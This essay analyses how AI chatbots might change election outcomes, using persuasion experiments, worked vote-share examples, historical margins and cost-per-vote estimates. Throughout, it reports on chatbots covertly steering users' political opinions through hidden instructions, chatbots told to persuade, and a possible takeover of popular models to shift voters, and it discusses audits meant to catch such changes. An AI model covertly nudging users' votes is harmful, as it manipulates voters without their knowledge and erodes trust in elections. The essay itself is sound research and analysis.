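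The approaches that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Focusing on information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Chatbots mainly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support a petition and the behaviour of people who did. If voting works similarly, a survey about candidates could miss a chatbot's effect on turnout.

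Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effects on attitudes and behaviour as uncorrelated, but their evidence for this is limited. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With only eight points, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation with their effects on attitudes harder to detect.

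Signing a petition is also an imperfect proxy for voting. Signing takes a minute, and people could do it right after the chatbot asked them to. A voter has to remember the conversation for days or weeks and then choose between candidates in private. These chatbots also had instructions to get people to act, while a default chatbot usually explains something and leaves the decision to the user.

Vote intention is an imperfect measure of how people vote, because some who plan to vote never do and others change their minds in the last week. Researchers can instead ask people after the election what they did, although some misremember or falsely say they voted for the winner.

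### What a sound study would report

A study of unintended influence would be much easier to judge if it reported:

- the exact model, date, system prompt and settings, with enough of the conversations to show whether the answers favoured a side
- how participants were recruited, what they believed the study was about, and how the researchers checked that people wrote the answers
- the number assigned to each group, the number who finished, and bounds on the effect if those shares differ
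- the result for everyone assigned, alongside any result that leaves people out
- how many people in each group talked about politics, and whether they chose to
- the effect in percentage points of the vote, with its confidence interval and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect
- every outcome measured, the preregistered plan and each departure from it
- a later measurement, with turnout from official records where possible

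## What the effects would mean for an election result

A chatbot's effect on voters changes who wins only if it is larger than the gap between the candidates and favours the one who would otherwise lose. Comparing the chain formula's rough estimate of the effect with the margins of real elections shows how close a contest would have to be for the effect to change the result.

### A worked example

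Suppose a million people vote in a contest between candidates A and B, and 8 percent of them, or 80,000, get political answers from a default chatbot. Suppose also that these answers raise A's support among the 80,000 by a net 1 percentage point, and that the whole effect lasts until they vote. A then gains 800 votes:

**0.08 × 1 point × 1.00 = 0.08 points of the total vote**

Each of those votes would otherwise have gone to B, so the gap between the candidates changes by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 points. The table varies the assumptions, first one at a time and then all together. The switching columns show the percentage of exposed voters who move to each candidate.

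| Case | Voters exposed | Switch to A | Switch to B | Share of shift lasting | Change in A's vote share (points) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8% | 1% | 0% | 100% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Wider reach | 30% | 1% | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fading | 8% | 1% | 0% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Mixed directions | 8% | 1% | 0.8% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Little-known contest | 8% | 3% | 0% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
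| All factors low | 5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| All factors high | 30% | 3% | 0% | 80% | 0.72 | 1.44 |

These inputs are all assumptions, though some are based on research. The 8 percent is Pew's figure for adults who used chatbots for election information, applied here to voters. The 30 percent is a guess that also counts people who read AI summaries above search results. The 40 percent is typical of one-month follow-ups in studies where chatbots were told to persuade people, and the 80 percent is higher to allow for answers read in the last week or so.

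The 1 percent figure matches the estimate by Velez and colleagues for a yes-or-no vote after eight weeks of secret steering, although that steering did not push everyone towards the same side. The 3 percent figure is close to what Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact on ballot measures. The other figures are arbitrary.

The highest result is 360 times the lowest. The formula can show which combinations of factors would matter, but researchers have not yet measured these factors for default chatbots, so the true combination is unknown.

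### How close an election would have to be

The next table shows the margins of some close contests. The last column gives the net percentage of exposed voters who would have had to switch to the loser to erase the margin, if 8 percent of voters were exposed.

| Contest | Winning margin (points) | Net switch needed among exposed voters |
|---|---|---|
| US president, Florida, 2000 | 0.009 | 0.06% |
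| US president, Georgia, 2020 | 0.24 | 1.5% |
| US president, Wisconsin, 2020 | 0.63 | 3.9% |
| Polish president, run-off, 2025 | 1.8 | 11% |
| UK referendum on leaving the European Union, 2016 | 3.8 | 24% |

Most of these votes took place before chatbots were common, so they only help show how large the effects would be. In Florida, the starting case would have changed the margin by about 9,300 votes, far more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won. But a rainstorm or a confusing ballot paper could also have changed the margin by 537 votes. In Poland, even the case with every factor set high would not have changed the winner.

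Margins as small as Florida's are rare. Suppose 1,000 two-candidate contests have margins spread evenly between a 10-point win for A and a 10-point win for B. A shift of 0.16 points towards A in all of them would change the winner in about eight, the ones where B led by less than 0.16 points. Those eight could still decide who controls a closely divided legislature.

### Why survey effects cannot be multiplied by the number of users

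Forty-nine percent of American adults had used a chatbot by February 2026. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot told to support Kamala Harris raised the share intending to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures gives a shift of about 1 point in vote share and 2 points in the margin, enough to overturn the Polish result.

Most of that shift disappears with more realistic inputs. Counting only the 8 percent who used chatbots for election information reduces it from 1 point to 0.17. If a third of the effect lasts, 0.06 points remain. Even that would require every chatbot to campaign for Harris.

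People also choose when to ask a chatbot about politics, and Velez and colleagues expect those who do to be hard to persuade. But a reader commenting on Free Systems' analysis argued that voters ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may affect them more. Both could be true of the same person. Someone who has followed every presidential debate may know nothing about the candidates for county judge, and an average effect across all contests would poorly describe the influence on either vote.

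Opposite effects can also cancel out between voters, between chatbots, or between issues. For example, a single chatbot might help the left on taxes and the right on crime.

Finally, a chatbot often replaces a source that has a slant of its own. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, observe that chatbots are increasingly replacing search engines, and consider an impact on elections inevitable. The size and direction of that impact depend on the slant of the source each voter stopped using. If a chatbot moves voters 1 point to the left, and they would otherwise have watched a television channel that moved them 1 point to the right, the switch makes a difference of 2 points. If the channel would also have moved them 1 point to the left, the switch makes no difference.

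### What could make the total larger

A few models now answer questions from millions of people, so their slants are less likely to average out than those of many separate sources. Suppose 100 newspapers with equal readerships each move their readers 1 point to the left or right, independently and at random. Most of these shifts cancel, leaving a typical net shift of 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1 points. With three chatbots instead, the typical net shift is 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.6 points. If all three move their users in the same direction, the net shift is the full 1 point. Tests have found that most leading chatbots lean left, which most resembles the last case, but nobody has shown that this lean moves voters by a point.

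Chatbots that search the web can also pick up the same slant from the same pages. Velez and colleagues suggest that biased sources could produce larger effects than the hidden instruction in their study did, and note growing concern about political attempts to shape chatbots' answers. In such attempts, the people behind the source would intend the influence even if the chatbot's maker did not.

Chatbot use also rises as the vote approaches. According to Anthropic, more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. If exposure doubled in the last week and the share of the effect that persisted until the vote rose from 40 to 80 percent, the effect of that week's answers would be four times as large.

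Fewer switched votes can change the result of a low-profile contest. The reader who commented on voters' uncertainty also described using chatbots to quickly look up county council elections that almost nobody follows in the news. If 5,000 people vote in such a race, 8 percent ask a chatbot, and a net 10 percent of those 400 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 80 votes. A 10 percent switch would be extraordinary in a presidential election, but more plausible where voters recognise neither name. Small contests can also be extremely close. A 2017 race for Virginia's House of Delegates was tied at 11,608 votes each, and officials drew the winner's name from a bowl.

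Chatbots could also affect turnout, though this usually changes the margin less than persuading the same number of people to switch. Suppose 80,000 eligible voters use a chatbot and 1 percent of them, or 800 people, vote only because of it. If those 800 favour A by 60 to 40, A gains 480 votes and B gains 320. The margin changes by 160 votes, a tenth of the change in the worked example, although the chatbot affected 800 people in both cases. If the new voters split evenly, the margin does not change. Changes in turnout would affect the margin most where one side's supporters use chatbots much more than the other's.

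### The cost of reaching a voter

Chen and colleagues' framework for persuasion risk, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, separates reaching a voter from persuading her, and adds the cost of reaching her. In simplified form, the calculation is:

**cost per vote = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on each person reached**

Campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that unskippable YouTube ads had recently cost about $50 per 1,000 showings, or 5 cents each. In the survey experiments, a video raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. But people in a survey have to watch and pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in a real campaign. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1 percent, which gives an effect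 of 0.05 points per viewer and a cost of $100 per vote.

Campaigns cannot make people talk to a chatbot, so the researchers tested three ways of recruiting them. They assumed that each conversation had the full 5-point effect.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies | $2.39 | $48 |

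*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published article puts the cost of chatbots at $48 to $75 per vote. The apparent saving over advertisements depends on cutting the advertisements' effect to 1 percent of its size in the survey while leaving the chatbots' effect at 100 percent, a difference Chen and colleagues acknowledge. With the experts' median of 14 percent, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote. Applying the same 14 percent to chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530. The framework helps show which quantities matter, but these experiments cannot establish which method is cheaper.

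The recruitment trial also qualifies Bailey and Torres's argument that low-cost chatbots will help campaigns with little money. Each conversation cost about 5 cents for running the model and $3.63 for recruiting someone to talk to it, so cheaper AI would barely reduce the total.

Chen and colleagues also concluded that advertisements were easier to scale up. They estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations with at least two user messages, and about 57,000 votes. The two methods would therefore win similar numbers of votes for every 10,000 people shown an advertisement, about five for YouTube and four for the chatbot. The chatbot figure again assumes that people recruited on Meta would be as easy to persuade as the survey participants,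 and the transcripts suggest that they were less willing to engage.

Unintended influence has almost no cost of exposure because voters start the conversations themselves, whereas a campaign's main difficulty is getting people to listen. Pew's 8 percent amounts to roughly 21 million American adults, about 18 times the number of conversations the Meta campaign would have produced. But the framework's 5-point effect comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. A default chatbot's effect is probably much smaller, and its size is the main uncertainty.

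### Whether attention protects voters

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI and news, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing an established view is harder still. The Meta trial supports him on attention. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, fewer than 1 percent wrote two messages to the chatbot.

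But a voter who asks a chatbot about the wealth tax is already paying attention, so Simon's point about attention is a better argument against the power of campaign chatbots than against unintended influence. His point about established views applies to both. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that people find reasons to discount information they disagree with, and will probably do the same with chatbots. They may do so less when an answer seems neutral, since people in the experiments with warnings resisted more once they suspected a bias.

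Past elections also give less reason for alarm. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects of generative AI predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional influences mattered more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why a technology that performs so well in experiments has left no evidence of success in real campaigns. If chatbots were moving elections by 5 or 10 points, somebody would probably have noticed. A shift of a tenth of a point would go unnoticed, so these arguments are much stronger against a large influence than a small one.

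The eight-week experiment more directly supports the view of Velez and colleagues that survey experiments overstate the risk. It found a tenfold gap between the effects of secret steering and one open conversation, so predictions that treat every chatbot user as having had a persuasive conversation are hard to defend. But the gap is weaker evidence about slanted answers to questions that voters themselves ask a chatbot. The researchers also accept that an effect as small as the one they found "could matter in a close election".

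### Large volumes and concentrated control

In Free Systems, Andrew Hall argues that a small share of a huge volume can still be important. When he advised Facebook, its executives often pointed out that political content made up only about 6 percent of what users saw, but many people still thought that a service used by billions could affect elections. Hall applies the same reasoning to the half a percent of Claude conversations that are about politics, and suggests that users may remember these conversations better than most others.

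Given his argument, a low percentage of conversations is not reassuring by itself, but even a large number may have little effect on the result because the electorate is also large. In a national election with 150 million votes, the starting case would shift 120,000 of them. Spread evenly across the country, that is only 4,000 in a state with 5 million voters. This would change the state's margin by 8,000, compared with Georgia's 2020 margin of 11,779. The number of conversations also doesn't indicate which candidate gains, and a million balanced explanations could leave the result unchanged.

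Others worry more about who controls chatbots than about how much people use them. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that as people come to rely on AI for election advice, malicious actors who gained control of the systems could persuade voters rapidly and on a large scale. A single change to a popular model, perhaps in the week before an election, could alter the answers all its users get, whereas influencing hundreds of newspapers would require winning over hundreds of editors.

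Velez and colleagues reply that such an effort would be either weak or easy to notice. They generated new replies to the opening messages of 437 conversations from their experiment, this time with an instruction to persuade openly. An AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the original, secretly steered replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. Open persuasion might therefore drive users away, although a predicted preference is weaker evidence than seeing people leave. The researchers also propose that independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. A company trying to push users left or right in general would have to change answers on many subjects, which would give auditors more chances to catch it.

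Those safeguards work best against a sudden, deliberate change. If a model has leaned one way since its release, an audit that looks for changes will miss the lean. To detect it, auditors would need an agreed standard of neutrality, which they don't have. Concentrated control matters even if every company acts in good faith, because one unnoticed mistake in training can reach millions of voters at once. Concentration also makes the mistake easier to correct, since one update can remove it everywhere.

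### Why the result alone cannot reveal the influence

Suppose candidate A wins by 0.1 points in an election where chatbots moved the margin 0.16 points in A's favour. Without chatbots, B would have won. But the official count would look the same if the weather, a late advertisement or a local scandal had shifted the margin by the same amount instead. Nobody can rerun the election without chatbots, and the secret ballot hides which voters changed their minds.

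Opinion polls can't supply the missing comparison. A random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points on a candidate's vote share. Measuring the share to within 0.08 points would take about 1.5 million people, and even that poll wouldn't show why people voted as they did. A surprising result doesn't point to chatbots either, since polls can miss by several points for many other reasons.

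This uncertainty can do harm even if chatbots change very few votes. Simon worries that people who believe AI is interfering in elections will trust elections less, whether or not the belief is true. After a narrow defeat, the losing side could blame chatbots, and no one could tell from the vote count whether the accusation was true.

Comparing places where many people use chatbots with places where few do would not solve the problem either. Suppose 12 percent of voters are exposed in some counties and 4 percent in others, with the same net 1-point effect on exposed voters. The expected difference in vote share is 0.08 points. If the swing from one election to the next typically varies between counties by 3 points for other reasons, researchers would need about 22,000 counties in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The United States has about 3,100. Even with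 enough counties, differences in age or income between the two groups could affect the swing by far more than 0.08 points.
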